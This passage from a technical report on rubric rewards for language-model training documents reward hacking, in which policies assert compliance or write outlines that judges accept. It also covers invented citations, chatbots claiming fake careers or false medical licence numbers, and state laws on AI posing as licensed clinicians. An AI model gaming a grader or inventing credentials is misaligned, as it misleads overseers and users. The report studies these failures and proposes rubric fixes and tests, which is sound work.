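The policy that wrote out its formulas had a different second stage, on-policy distillation (the "OPD" in the paper's title). It generated its own answers while the larger model, which had access to the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next token. After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889.

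Wang and colleagues suggest that the first policy picked up a few claims of compliance from the sample answers, and that reinforcement learning then made them more common because the judge accepted them. This fits the results, but they didn't test it by removing such claims from the samples.

In a second run, the policy learned a shortcut even though the larger model wasn't told to maximise the score. It wrote outlines that told the reader what to discuss. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote "Provide a quantitative example" instead of giving one, and earned 30 points out of 30. By step 896, the researchers' search for lists of instructions flagged 42.6% of the responses, though some of these may have been legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

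Neither run shows the effect of a confidence item, because the researchers didn't add one. The judge accepted a flat assertion as proof. In the experiment with planted biases, a policy eventually learned to praise itself because of a 0.5 bonus, whereas here the bonus came from the judge's own mistakes. Moonshot's rule against explaining how well a response meets the request targets this behaviour. To test whether a judge is vulnerable, an auditor can replace the body of a good answer with a sentence claiming the content is there, and see how many points it still earns.

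The regrading tests whether the required content is present, not whether it is true, so a made-up derivation would supply text to quote. The researchers also told a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, that ordinary mistakes and hallucinations don't count as reward hacking. That is reasonable in a study of missing content, but even the regraded scores may include credit for invented facts.

### Invented citations

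The same limit applies to citations. If an item asks for evidence and the judge must quote it, "Hartmann's 2019 trial of 2,318 patients" is ideal because it is short, specific and on topic.

A citation contains several claims, which an auditor can check in order of cost:

1. *The work exists.* A search for the author, year and title usually settles this.
2. *The details belong together.* A policy may combine a real author with a title that someone else wrote, or with the wrong year.
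3. *The work supports the statement.* Someone has to read it, because a real trial of ibuprofen might not have included anyone on lisinopril.

A judge without search can't reliably make any of these checks. It may recognise a famous paper, but it could also reject a real paper published after its training and accept an invented one with a plausible title. An instruction to "fail any citation you don't recognise" would train the policy to cite famous works, whether or not they support the claim.

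Items that count citations create a direct incentive to invent them. Suppose "Cites at least two studies" is worth 4 points, and the policy can reliably recall only one relevant study. A response that cites that study and adds, "I don't know of a second one," scores 0, while a response that adds an invented study scores 4. As noted earlier, the rewording test misses items like this one.

Mahmoud and colleagues told their rubric-free judges to count false claims, fabricated references and medically incorrect statements. All of these went into a single score for factual correctness, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.85-point loss came from references. The instructions included no documents to check against, so the judges may have missed inventions that looked plausible.

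An auditor can collect every citation in a policy's answers to a fixed set of questions, before and after training, and look each one up. The auditor should report both the share of citations that are false and the average number of false citations per answer. If a policy goes from citing one study per answer to citing four, and 20% of its citations are still false, that average rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The auditor should also record how often the answers state that the policy has no source, since a fall in that number may be the earliest sign that a citation item is working badly.

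If the policy has a search tool, much of this can be automatic. A program can compare each citation with the pages the policy opened and fail any that don't match. The check can then become part of the reward, for example in methods that score each claim separately, which the next section covers.

### Invented credentials

An invented credential, such as "In my twenty years as a cardiologist", encourages readers to trust a claim because of a career that never happened. It also gives them nothing to look up, whereas they could at least search for a named study.

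Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, measured how often models disclose that they are AI when assigned a profession. The study tested sixteen open models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and others, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Four system prompts (instructions a developer places before the conversation) each gave the model a human professional identity. One described a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience and work at top medical centres. For comparison, two neutral conditions used an empty prompt and a prompt describing an AI assistant.

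Each model then answered four questions about its expertise, starting with how it acquired its knowledge. Running 50 conversations for each combination of model and prompt produced 19,200 answers. A language model marked an answer as disclosing if the answer stated or implied that it came from an AI, such as by describing the model's training or denying human experience.

| Prompt | Answers that disclosed AI identity |
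|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| No prompt | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The average across the four professions was 36.2%. On the first question, before any follow-up, it was 35.4% for the financial adviser and 3.8% for the neurosurgeon. These differences may not come from the professions themselves, because Diep tested one wording for each, and the financial adviser's prompt described a less distinguished career.

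#### Disclosure and fabrication

The percentages don't measure how many answers contained an invented biography. The study would count an answer as non-disclosure even if it only discussed the limits of medical knowledge and never mentioned a career. An answer could also count as disclosure by mentioning its training data, then continue in character.

In one neurosurgeon conversation that Diep describes, the model's responses included an invented history of medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years, along with acknowledgements of uncertainty and limitations. An auditor who only counts hedges could therefore praise a response for its caution while the reader trusts it because of the made-up career, so rubric items that reward caution don't remove this problem.

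#### The instruction that helped

In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and changed the instructions around it.

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Answers that disclosed AI identity |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |

The specific instruction worked far better than the general one, perhaps because a model can follow "prioritize honesty" by giving accurate surgical facts in character. Most of the models could evidently disclose while keeping the role. Twelve of the sixteen improved by more than 10 percentage points, but the change ranged from a loss of 8.0 points to a gain of 89.5, so a developer can't assume the specific instruction will work on a given model.

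Using a bigger model does not solve the problem either. Average disclosure rates across the four professions ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% depending on the model, and their correlation with model size was weak and not statistically significant. Even within one model, the rate for one profession did not reliably predict the rate for another. In some models, the rates for financial adviser and neurosurgeon differed by 55 to 69 percentage points. A team should therefore test every role it plans to use, with the exact prompt it will deploy.

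Diep studied prompts and trained no models, so the study shows that an assigned biography can suppress disclosure, but not that rewarding an expert manner would do the same. The closest example from training comes from Huang and colleagues, whose model invented a trek through the Alps after being trained on a rubric that valued lived experience. The rubric item "Sounds like an experienced mortgage adviser" could plausibly encourage a model to invent a career in the same way. A team can check by asking the trained policy how it acquired its knowledge, using a prompt that gives it no professional role.

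### The law on implied licences

In health care, an invented credential can be illegal as well as misleading. The clearest American statute is the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025). The governor approved it on 11 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

California has long prohibited people without a licence from using titles that imply one. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, those rules explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that misrepresented themselves as medical providers. The new law makes the following changes:

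- The existing rules on titles now apply to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the restricted terms in its advertising or functionality.
- An AI system may not use a term, letter or phrase that implies that a licensed human is providing its care, advice, reports or assessments.
- Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.
- The licensing board for the profession in question has jurisdiction and can seek a court order.

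The word "functionality" matters most for training, because it extends the law beyond a company's marketing. The California Board of Psychology's *AB 489 (Bonta) Chapter 615, Statutes of 2025*, an advisory on the new law, lists chatbots among the things an investigation may review. If a chatbot called itself a doctor in a thousand conversations, a board could in principle count a thousand violations. The law names both developers and deployers, so both the company that trained a model and a clinic that runs it could be liable.

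The "cardiologist" answer is the most likely of the three ibuprofen answers to break this law. The one with the invented trial probably wouldn't, since the law concerns implied licences, not false evidence. A confident tone doesn't break it either, unless the answer also includes a term or phrase that implies a licence. But the California Board of Psychology describes the prohibition more broadly, to include "clinical terminology" that could lead a consumer to believe the system is a licensed provider. That reading matters to rubric authors who reward clinical vocabulary, although the statute itself doesn't mention vocabulary.

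The law has no exception for role-play or for a disclaimer elsewhere in the conversation, though a board or court could decide that a disclaimer changes what a phrase implies. It covers only the health professions that California licenses under the same division of its code, so it does not apply to a false claim to be a mortgage adviser.

#### Other states

Under Tennessee's law, anyone who develops or deploys an AI system may not "advertise or represent to the public" that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. LexBlog (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 1 April 2026 and that it took effect on 1 July. Individuals can sue under it without waiting for the state.

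The Tennessee Department of Health lists the act as Public Chapter 647 and summarises the bill as introduced, which would have prohibited a system that itself makes such representations. The sentence that LexBlog quotes from the law instead concerns representations by the developer or deployer. Under that wording, it is less clear than under California's whether a chatbot's own claim to be a therapist counts as a representation by its developer.

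Nebraska passed a similar rule in April 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that a conversational AI service must tell users they are talking to an AI and may not present itself as designed to provide professional mental or behavioural health care. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the effective date for both this rule and an Idaho law that closely resembles it.

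Some states restrict AI therapy itself as well as what companies claim about it. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. It uses "ban" broadly, since the provision quoted from Tennessee's law concerns how a company describes its system. Maine's law goes further. Hooper Lundy reports that it prohibits offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional delivers it. Under such a rule, disclosing that the therapist is an AI would not make the service legal. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives 12 August 2026 as the date Colorado's law took effect, and notes that the bans rely largely on the states' power to license mental health professionals.

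#### Lawsuits over chatbots that act as doctors

Older licensing laws can also apply to AI systems. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a role-playing site, in May 2026. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, dates the State Board of Medicine's complaint to 1 May and calls it the first action of its kind by a state medical board.

A key part of the state's argument is that a chatbot gave a false medical licence number. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, found the same behaviour on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI). A reporter chose or created a doctor character on each site, described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. All five chatbots gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted. The reporter had asked for a doctor character, so the result doesn't show that the chatbots would claim a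 licence unasked. A licence number is both an exact figure and a credential, and unlike Hartmann's trial, it could be checked automatically against an official register.

A chatbot's advice could be grounds for a lawsuit even if the chatbot never claims a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a complaint that treats the advice itself as the unlicensed practice of medicine in California. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT told him there were "no dangerous interactions" between two drugs and supported his decision to stop taking a third. He also acknowledges in the complaint that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. If a court accepted the argument, a firm and specific instruction about a drug could create liability even if the chatbot used no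 false title and openly said it was an AI.

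## Rewriting tone items so that honest doubt is not penalised

When an auditor marks a tone item for narrowing or removal, the item's author usually still wants to reward something, such as answers that readers can find quickly or advice they can act on. A rewritten item can keep most of these aims. The easiest rewrites change only the wording. Others need a label for each prompt, a known answer, or a new way of adding up the points, so an author can try them in roughly that order.

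The table rewrites eight items, most of them from the earlier examples. The new items and their weights are invented.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Answers in a confident tone | Gives the answer in the first two sentences (+2) |
| Contains no disclaimers about its own reliability | Any doubt it expresses names the doubtful fact and the reason (+2) |
| Offers a single, well-defined answer | Chooses one option if the question gives the facts needed to choose; otherwise answers for each case or asks for the missing fact (+5) |
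| Avoids unnecessary hedging | Contains a caveat that would fit almost any answer on the subject (−2) |
| Sounds like an experienced mortgage adviser | Says when the early-exit charge applies (+4); claims personal experience, clients or a licence (−8) |
| Cites at least two studies | Cites a study that is not among the pages the policy opened (−8) |
| Answers decisively (for a question with a known answer) | Is right and contains no hedge (+1); is wrong and contains no hedge (−9) |
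| Explains clearly and confidently how the early-exit charge works | Explains correctly how the charge works (+5); does so in plain words (+1, only if the explanation is correct) |

### Function instead of manner

The item "Answers in a confident tone" describes how a response should sound. To rewrite it, the author can ask what a reader would gain from a response that met it. A borrower, for example, might find the recommendation without reading three paragraphs, so the item could become "Gives the recommendation in the first two sentences". Or she might know what to do next, so it could become "Names the next step". A response can meet both new items and still include "I can't predict rates".

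OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, gives the rule of thumb that a model should mention doubt when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It also lists causes of doubt, including gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information, an unclear request, and events that nobody can predict. A rubric writer can turn this into an item such as "Says what is uncertain and why". "The charge may have changed, because my figures could be out of date" meets this item, but "I might be wrong" doesn't, because it states neither the uncertain fact nor the reason. The reason also helps the reader judge whether they can settle the doubt, since they can look up a current charge but not a future interest rate.

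The new item must be one that a judge can apply consistently. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 finance and law professionals write 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. Their rules are a good test for any rewrite:

- A criterion covers exactly one aspect of the response.
- Most readers would agree on whether a response meets it.
- It contains all the information needed to apply it.
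- It describes something present in the response. If that thing is undesirable, the criterion has a negative weight.

The item "Avoids unnecessary hedging" breaks at least two of these rules, because readers will disagree about what is "unnecessary" and the item describes an absence. Other experts who reviewed the finished criteria accepted 93.9% of them. When applying the criteria to responses, the language model o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Both scores show only moderate agreement, even with careful wording.

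### Items that depend on the evidence

If a rubric rewards "Says what is uncertain and why" on every prompt, the policy will express doubt on every prompt, even those with a plain answer. The rubric author therefore has to decide which prompts call for doubt.

HealthBench's criteria for responding under uncertainty distinguish between no uncertainty, irreducible uncertainty, and reducible uncertainty, which more information would resolve. A rubric author can label each prompt the same way and write different items for each label.

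| Uncertainty in the question | Example | Suitable item |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible | "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" | Asks which tablets, or answers for each common type |
| Irreducible | "How far will this tablet lower my blood pressure?" | Gives a typical range and says that individual results vary within it |
| None | "Is ibuprofen an anti-inflammatory drug?" | Answers yes; a caveat loses points |

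In the second row, "Individual results vary" is part of the answer because it explains the range, though it would be an empty hedge in most answers.

PRBench has a "Handling Uncertainty" category in both finance and law for responses that deal with incomplete or ambiguous information by stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions, or presenting alternative scenarios. In law, the scenarios should explain how the law applies to different facts. Disclaimers belong to a separate legal category for risk and ethics, so a response can't earn uncertainty points by telling the user to consult a lawyer. GPT-5 scored highest in both fields for handling uncertainty and for practical usefulness. One model's scores are limited evidence, but they are a counterexample to the idea that an answer must hide its doubts to be useful.

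The rubric author also has to decide whether an item should reward a question or a stated assumption. In one OpenAI example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the drug's name rather than give a bare "I can't answer that" or guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, however, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to correct the assumption. OpenAI counts the question "Which Rochester?" as a fault. A wrong guess about a pill could harm the user, whereas she can correct a wrong guess about colleges with one more message. The author should therefore specify, in any item for prompts with reducible uncertainty, whether an assumption is acceptable.

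Labels like these record only what is uncertain about the question, so they miss gaps in the policy's own knowledge. "Does this brand contain a diuretic?" has a definite answer, so a labeller would choose "none", but a policy that doesn't recognise the brand should still say so. A team can sample the policy's answers to such prompts repeatedly and penalise caveats only where the answers are almost always right. It should repeat the check during training, because the policy's reliability can change.

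### Penalising only empty hedges

Removing every penalty for hedging would bring back the evasive answers that led people to write these items. Developers still treat such answers as a fault. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", so OpenAI evidently doesn't regard more assertive wording as the solution.

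A judge can recognise an empty hedge by checking whether it would also fit the answer to another question on the same subject. "Everyone is different, so results may vary" is empty because it would fit an answer about ibuprofen, antibiotics or sleep. "I am less sure about lisinopril without knowing how well your kidneys work" would make no sense in most of those answers.

The judge will still make mistakes. If an empty hedge loses 2 points and the judge wrongly marks one useful hedge in five as empty, each useful hedge costs the policy 0.4 points on average. In a group that ties on content, GRPO could turn even this small loss into a large update. An author can limit the damage in several ways:

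- Keep the weight small. PRBench gives minor faults between −1 and −3 on a scale that runs to −10.
- Exempt abstentions by name, with an example such as "I don't recognise that brand".
- Deduct once per response. A penalty for every hedge would cost an answer with four real doubts more chances of a wrong verdict than an answer with one.

This item removes clutter but doesn't make the policy calibrated. The policy could learn to mention kidneys in every answer about blood pressure, and the judge would accept that as a specific doubt even if the policy's reliability didn't depend on kidneys.

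### Checkable content in place of "sounds expert"

To replace an expertise item, the rubric writer needs to find out what experts get right that the policy gets wrong. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) did this for a customer-support agent that answers questions about a referral programme. Professional assessors reviewed 674 of the agent's answers, and the researchers turned the errors into 14 yes-or-no checks. They kept the ten that the agent failed in more than 5% of dialogues and significantly more often than human operators did. The errors included confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it, leaving out when a bonus would arrive, and ignoring a customer's frustration.

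These checks and a penalty for failing to address the customer's need replaced a general score for following the agent's instructions. The share of text answers that a judge flagged as hallucinated or against the rules fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. The checks and the penalty were introduced together, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

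Stoianov and colleagues also trained a version whose reward included matching templates based on operators' replies. This version resembled the operators more closely, but the judge flagged 23.5% of its text answers, compared with 8.6% for the final version. In a live trial, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final version. The templates covered what to tell customers as well as how to present it, so this isn't a clean test of an expertise item. It does show that a model can resemble a competent professional more closely and still be less useful.

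Imitating real experts can also teach an agent to state facts it has no way of checking. Using only the sources available to the support agent, a verification agent could confirm just 74.8% of 8,680 factual claims in the operators' replies. Many of the other claims may have been true, because the operators could see customer records that the support agent couldn't. A rubric can cause the same problem if its reference answer comes from a specialist who examined the patient.

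Content items don't stop a policy from inventing a career, so the rubric also needs an item that penalises it. "Is honest about its nature" is probably too general, since Diep found that a specific instruction to disclose worked much better than a general request for honesty. "Claims to have treated patients, advised clients, held a licence or worked in the field" names the behaviour and still lets the policy report what cardiologists usually advise. PRBench gives weights between −8 and −10 to severe errors that make a response invalid, harmful or unethical, and an invented medical career belongs in that range.

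### Paying for firmness only when it is right

None of these rewrites teaches a policy when to be sure. The points for firmness would have to depend on whether the answer is right, as the earlier calculation showed.

Suppose a firm right answer earns a bonus of $d$ points, a firm wrong answer loses $kd$ points, and a hedged answer is unaffected. If the policy is right with probability $p$, leaving out the hedge changes its expected score by

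$$pd-(1-p)kd,$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k=9$, a firm tone raises the expected score only if the policy is right more than 90% of the time. With $k=3$, the threshold is 75%. The threshold doesn't depend on the bonus $d$, so the author can make $d$ small.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues) proposes stating a confidence target in the prompt, so that the model knows how sure it should be before it answers. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, a target of $t$ requires a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Because the target is in the prompt, it can be set lower for a quiz than for a clinic, and the same model can adjust how readily it guesses.

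#### Checking the points against a ranking

An author can check a scheme like this against the ranking in the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, which puts a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI adds that this is no reason for a model to avoid expressing uncertainty. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those updates don't mention the ranking, although the second lists a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Anyone who borrows the ranking should quote it from the current edition.

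The table gives the points for each outcome if a right answer earns 5 and a wrong one loses 5.

| Outcome | Fixed bonus of 2 for firmness | +1 if firm and right, −9 if firm and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, right | 7 | 6 |
| Hedged, right | 5 | 5 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged, wrong | −5 | −5 |
| Firm, wrong | −3 | −14 |

The fixed bonus breaks the ranking by scoring a confident error above a hedged one. The conditional bonus keeps the ranking. Under it, the best choice is to abstain when $p$ is below 0.5, hedge when it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and answer firmly when it is above 0.9.

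The rubric's author also has to check the gaps between the scores, not just their order. Scores of 7, 5, 0, −5 and −6 also follow OpenAI's ranking, but dropping the hedge would then gain 2 points when the answer is right and lose only 1 when it is wrong. The policy would score best by abstaining when $p$ is below about 0.46 and answering firmly above that, so it would never have a reason to hedge.

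#### Ways the payment can fail

The reward formula can erase the deduction. If the rubric has no other items, the formula with a floor at zero gives an abstention, a hedged error and a firm error the same score of 0. The formula that credits a response for avoiding negative items preserves the gaps between outcomes. Dividing by the total weight of 20 gives the five outcomes scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.

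Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also undo the effect of $k$. Consider a group of four right answers, two firm and two hedged. The firm ones score 6 and the hedged ones 5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. If all four answers are wrong, the firm ones score −14 and the hedged ones −5, which gives −1 and +1. The two updates are equally strong, even though the penalty is nine times the bonus. If a policy can't distinguish the questions it always gets right from those it always gets wrong, training will favour firmness once it gets more than half of them right, instead of nine-tenths. GRPO without the division keeps the intended threshold.

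A judge's mistakes matter more when $k$ is large. Suppose $k=9$ and the judge fails one right answer in ten. A firm answer that is certainly right then gains 0.9 points on average from the bonus and loses 0.9 from the deduction, so firmness never raises the average score. Passing wrong answers has the opposite effect. The larger Llama judge described earlier made both kinds of error. At its pass rates and $k=9$, the two effects nearly cancel, and the threshold would be about 0.92. An author should calculate the threshold from the actual judge's error rates before choosing $k$.

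#### Rewarding a stated probability

A conditional payment distinguishes only between firm and hedged answers. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy state a probability $q$ with its answer and use the Brier score as a penalty. They call the method RLCR. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y-(q-y)^2.$$

A policy that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, 0.40 if it states 100%, and 0.45 if it states 50%. For any probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. That maximum is $p^2$, so being right more often still increases the reward. Damani and colleagues report that training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on tasks unlike those in training, whereas training on correctness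 alone made calibration worse.

Stating a number is a drawback for a team that wants conversational answers. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them, and to write "I think" or "It might be" instead. The experiments with human advisers suggest that users may accept probabilities better than this rule implies. A team could also hide the number from users, but then it would have to test whether the wording they see still matches it.

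### When nobody has the answer

Responses to questions without a single right answer often contain facts that a program or judge can check, so a rubric can make credit for firmness depend on whether those facts are correct. This addresses the objection that conditional credit needs a known answer, while rubrics came into use for questions that have none.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, separate the criteria a program can check from those that need a judge. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model can't see the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. In three training runs on tasks with images, the whole method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with checking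 only the final answer. In a medical rubric, a program could check a stated dose this way, and firmness about the dose could then earn points if the dose is correct and lose them if it is wrong.

Stoianov and colleagues checked individual claims. Leaving aside some bonuses and penalties, their reward for an answer is

$$R = p\,(0.3+0.7c),$$

where $p$ now stands for precision, the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved evidence supports, and $c$ for coverage, the share of the operator's verified claims that the answer includes. Suppose an answer makes four supported claims and covers half of what it should. Its reward is 1 × 0.65, or 0.65. If the agent adds an impressive but unsupported fifth claim, precision falls to 0.8 and the reward to 0.52. An expertise item would have paid for that claim.

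The final agent, trained from the open model Qwen3.6-27B, had 8.6% of its text answers flagged in offline tests, compared with 13.6% for a version that learned by imitating filtered answers from GPT-5.5. Its answers were better grounded, but they addressed the customer's need less often (71.5% compared with 80.4%). In an eight-day randomised test, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the company's existing bot. Fewer customers made contact again within 48 hours (28.9% compared with 34.1%), which suggests that the agent wasn't just closing unresolved cases.

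Precision of this kind measures whether the evidence supports a claim, so if the knowledge base is wrong, a confident answer that repeats its error gets full marks. For a question about taste or the distant future, there may be no evidence to check. Agreement among the policy's own answers is a possible substitute, but it misses errors the policy makes every time. Where none of these checks is available, the rubric shouldn't reward firmness.

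### Keeping cautious answers from becoming thin

Penalties for unsupported claims can also go too far, because a model can avoid errors by saying very little. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured this by training the same models with different rewards. In the table, which shows results for Qwen3-4B, a fully supported answer has no unsupported or contradictory sentences. Coverage is the share of a question-specific list of key points that the answer includes.

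| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but removed more than a quarter of the claims. In a small DeepSeek model, the same reward cut the average number of claims from 19.4 to 8.6. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect, much like the presence-based rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

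The mixed reward gives 50% of its weight to support, 40% to coverage, and 10% to whether a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. An unsupported sentence can therefore remove at most half of the total reward. Both models improved on all three measures, except that DeepSeek made slightly fewer claims. They also did better than their untrained versions on two kinds of task outside the training set, one of them creative writing. Rewarding support alone made both models worse on those tasks.

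Stoianov and colleagues found a similar conflict in their customer-support study. An agent rewarded only for precision addressed the customer's need in 61.8% of cases. One rewarded only for coverage did so in 86.8%, but the judge flagged 76.7% of its text answers. The researchers also gave reduced credit to replies without factual claims, since such replies can't contain false ones.

A policy can exploit a reward for caution by giving thin answers or by hedging defensively. Neither study rewarded hedges, so they don't show how quickly a policy would learn to add them, but the remedy is probably similar to the one for thin answers. A rubric that rewards stated doubt should also include items for the content a useful answer needs. The training set should contain enough prompts with no uncertainty, on which a hedge loses points. Before training, a team can test whether the finished rubric gives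 credit for generic caution.

### Making tone points depend on content

An author may want to keep a tone item but stop it from compensating for missing content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the best evidence on whether such compensation does harm. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on summed medical items, its score rose on rubrics like those used in training. But its score for appropriateness, based on physicians' criteria that it hadn't trained on, fell by more than half. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

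The researchers' method, ProRubric, sorts the items for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every item in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if the response has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care.

| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Score on rubrics like those in training |
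|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Items summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Items summed, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole list judged with one score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the items without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Shorter responses recovered almost nothing, so length wasn't the main cause. All the reward-trained models remained well below the untrained one. Points still add up across groups, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Fine-tuning on sample answers released with the rubrics, without reinforcement learning, reached 66.3. A team that cares mostly about appropriate medical answers might do better with good examples than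 with a better rubric.

Grouping also worked less well in science, where keeping the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The researchers didn't study tone items in any field, but simple calculations for such items show that the direction of the dependence matters.

Suppose "Says correctly whether the tablet contains a diuretic" is worth 5 points and "Answers decisively" is worth 2. If an author puts both in one group, a correct answer with a hedge fails the second item and loses all 7 points. This penalises honest doubt far more than a simple sum, under which the answer would lose only 2. The tone points should depend on the content, but a correct answer should earn its content points whatever its tone.

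Giving a firm answer the 2 extra points only if it is right is better than a fixed bonus, because confident errors no longer earn tone points. With a 5-point penalty for errors, this raises the guessing threshold from 0.3 to about 0.42. But a policy that is right with probability $p$ still gains $2p$ points on average by dropping a hedge, which is 1.9 points at 95% and 0.4 at 20%. This gain is never negative, so hedging can score higher only if the rubric makes an extra deduction for firm errors.

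A failure clause can apply such a deduction without a reference answer, as long as the judge can see the fault in the text. For the ibuprofen question, the clause might be "The advice doesn't count if it states as certain something that depends on which tablets the user takes." The response that said "You must never combine the two" would then lose its points for advice, while one that said "It depends on the drug" would keep them.

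A stricter approach makes the whole reward depend on the essential items. Yu and colleagues set it to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so additional criteria count only if the response passes that test. But a firm error, a hedged error and an honest abstention would then all score zero. Guessing would be penalised no more than abstaining, unless the rubric writer worded the essential item so that "I don't recognise that brand" could satisfy it.

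*From Refuse to Richness* also reports that rewards with such all-or-nothing conditions transferred poorly to other tasks. A version of ProRubric that instead gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3 for appropriateness, about the same as the strict version. A rubric author can therefore make only the tone points conditional and score the content items separately.

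## Testing an item before training and watching the run

A rewritten item can seem sound and still reward the wrong answers, because the judge may interpret it differently from its author or other items may outweigh it. Before paying for a training run, the author can check for this in about a day by scoring a set of answers whose correct ranking they already know.

### The ranking test

The item's author needs some questions with a known answer and some that nobody could answer from the prompt alone. Deleting a detail from an answerable question is a quick way to make an unanswerable one. *Wrong with Confidence* paired each of 142 questions with a version that left out the detail identifying its subject, such as Geronimo's name in a question about his tribe. Some of the shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer, so the author should read each one. Questions about a brand that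 doesn't exist also work.

The test has four steps:

1. For each answerable question, write five responses: a firm right answer, a hedged right answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer, and a firm wrong answer. For each unanswerable question, write an abstention, a hedged guess and a firm guess.
2. Keep the facts the same in each firm and hedged pair. A language model can write the versions, but a person should read a sample. For *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a study of judges' biases, the researchers read 50 examples of each new type to confirm that the added wording sounded natural and left the facts unchanged.
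3. Score every response with the whole rubric, using the judge, instructions and reward formula planned for training.
4. Count how often each response outscores the one that should rank just below it. Treat ties as failures, because a tie gives the policy no reason to prefer the better answer.

Step 1 lists the responses from best to worst, in line with OpenAI's ranking. The test should include the judge's instructions because they affect how easily a confident tone sways the verdict. When *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers more assertive, the probabilities of the judges' verdicts shifted by at most about 0.02 under the most robust instructions and by 0.08 to 0.14 under the least robust.

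#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An author has 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions about medicines, with 420 responses in total. The rubric gives 5 points for a right answer and deducts 5 for a wrong one or for any guess at an unanswerable question. The old item adds 2 points for "Answers decisively". The rewritten item adds 1 point for a firm, right answer and deducts 9 for a firm, wrong one.

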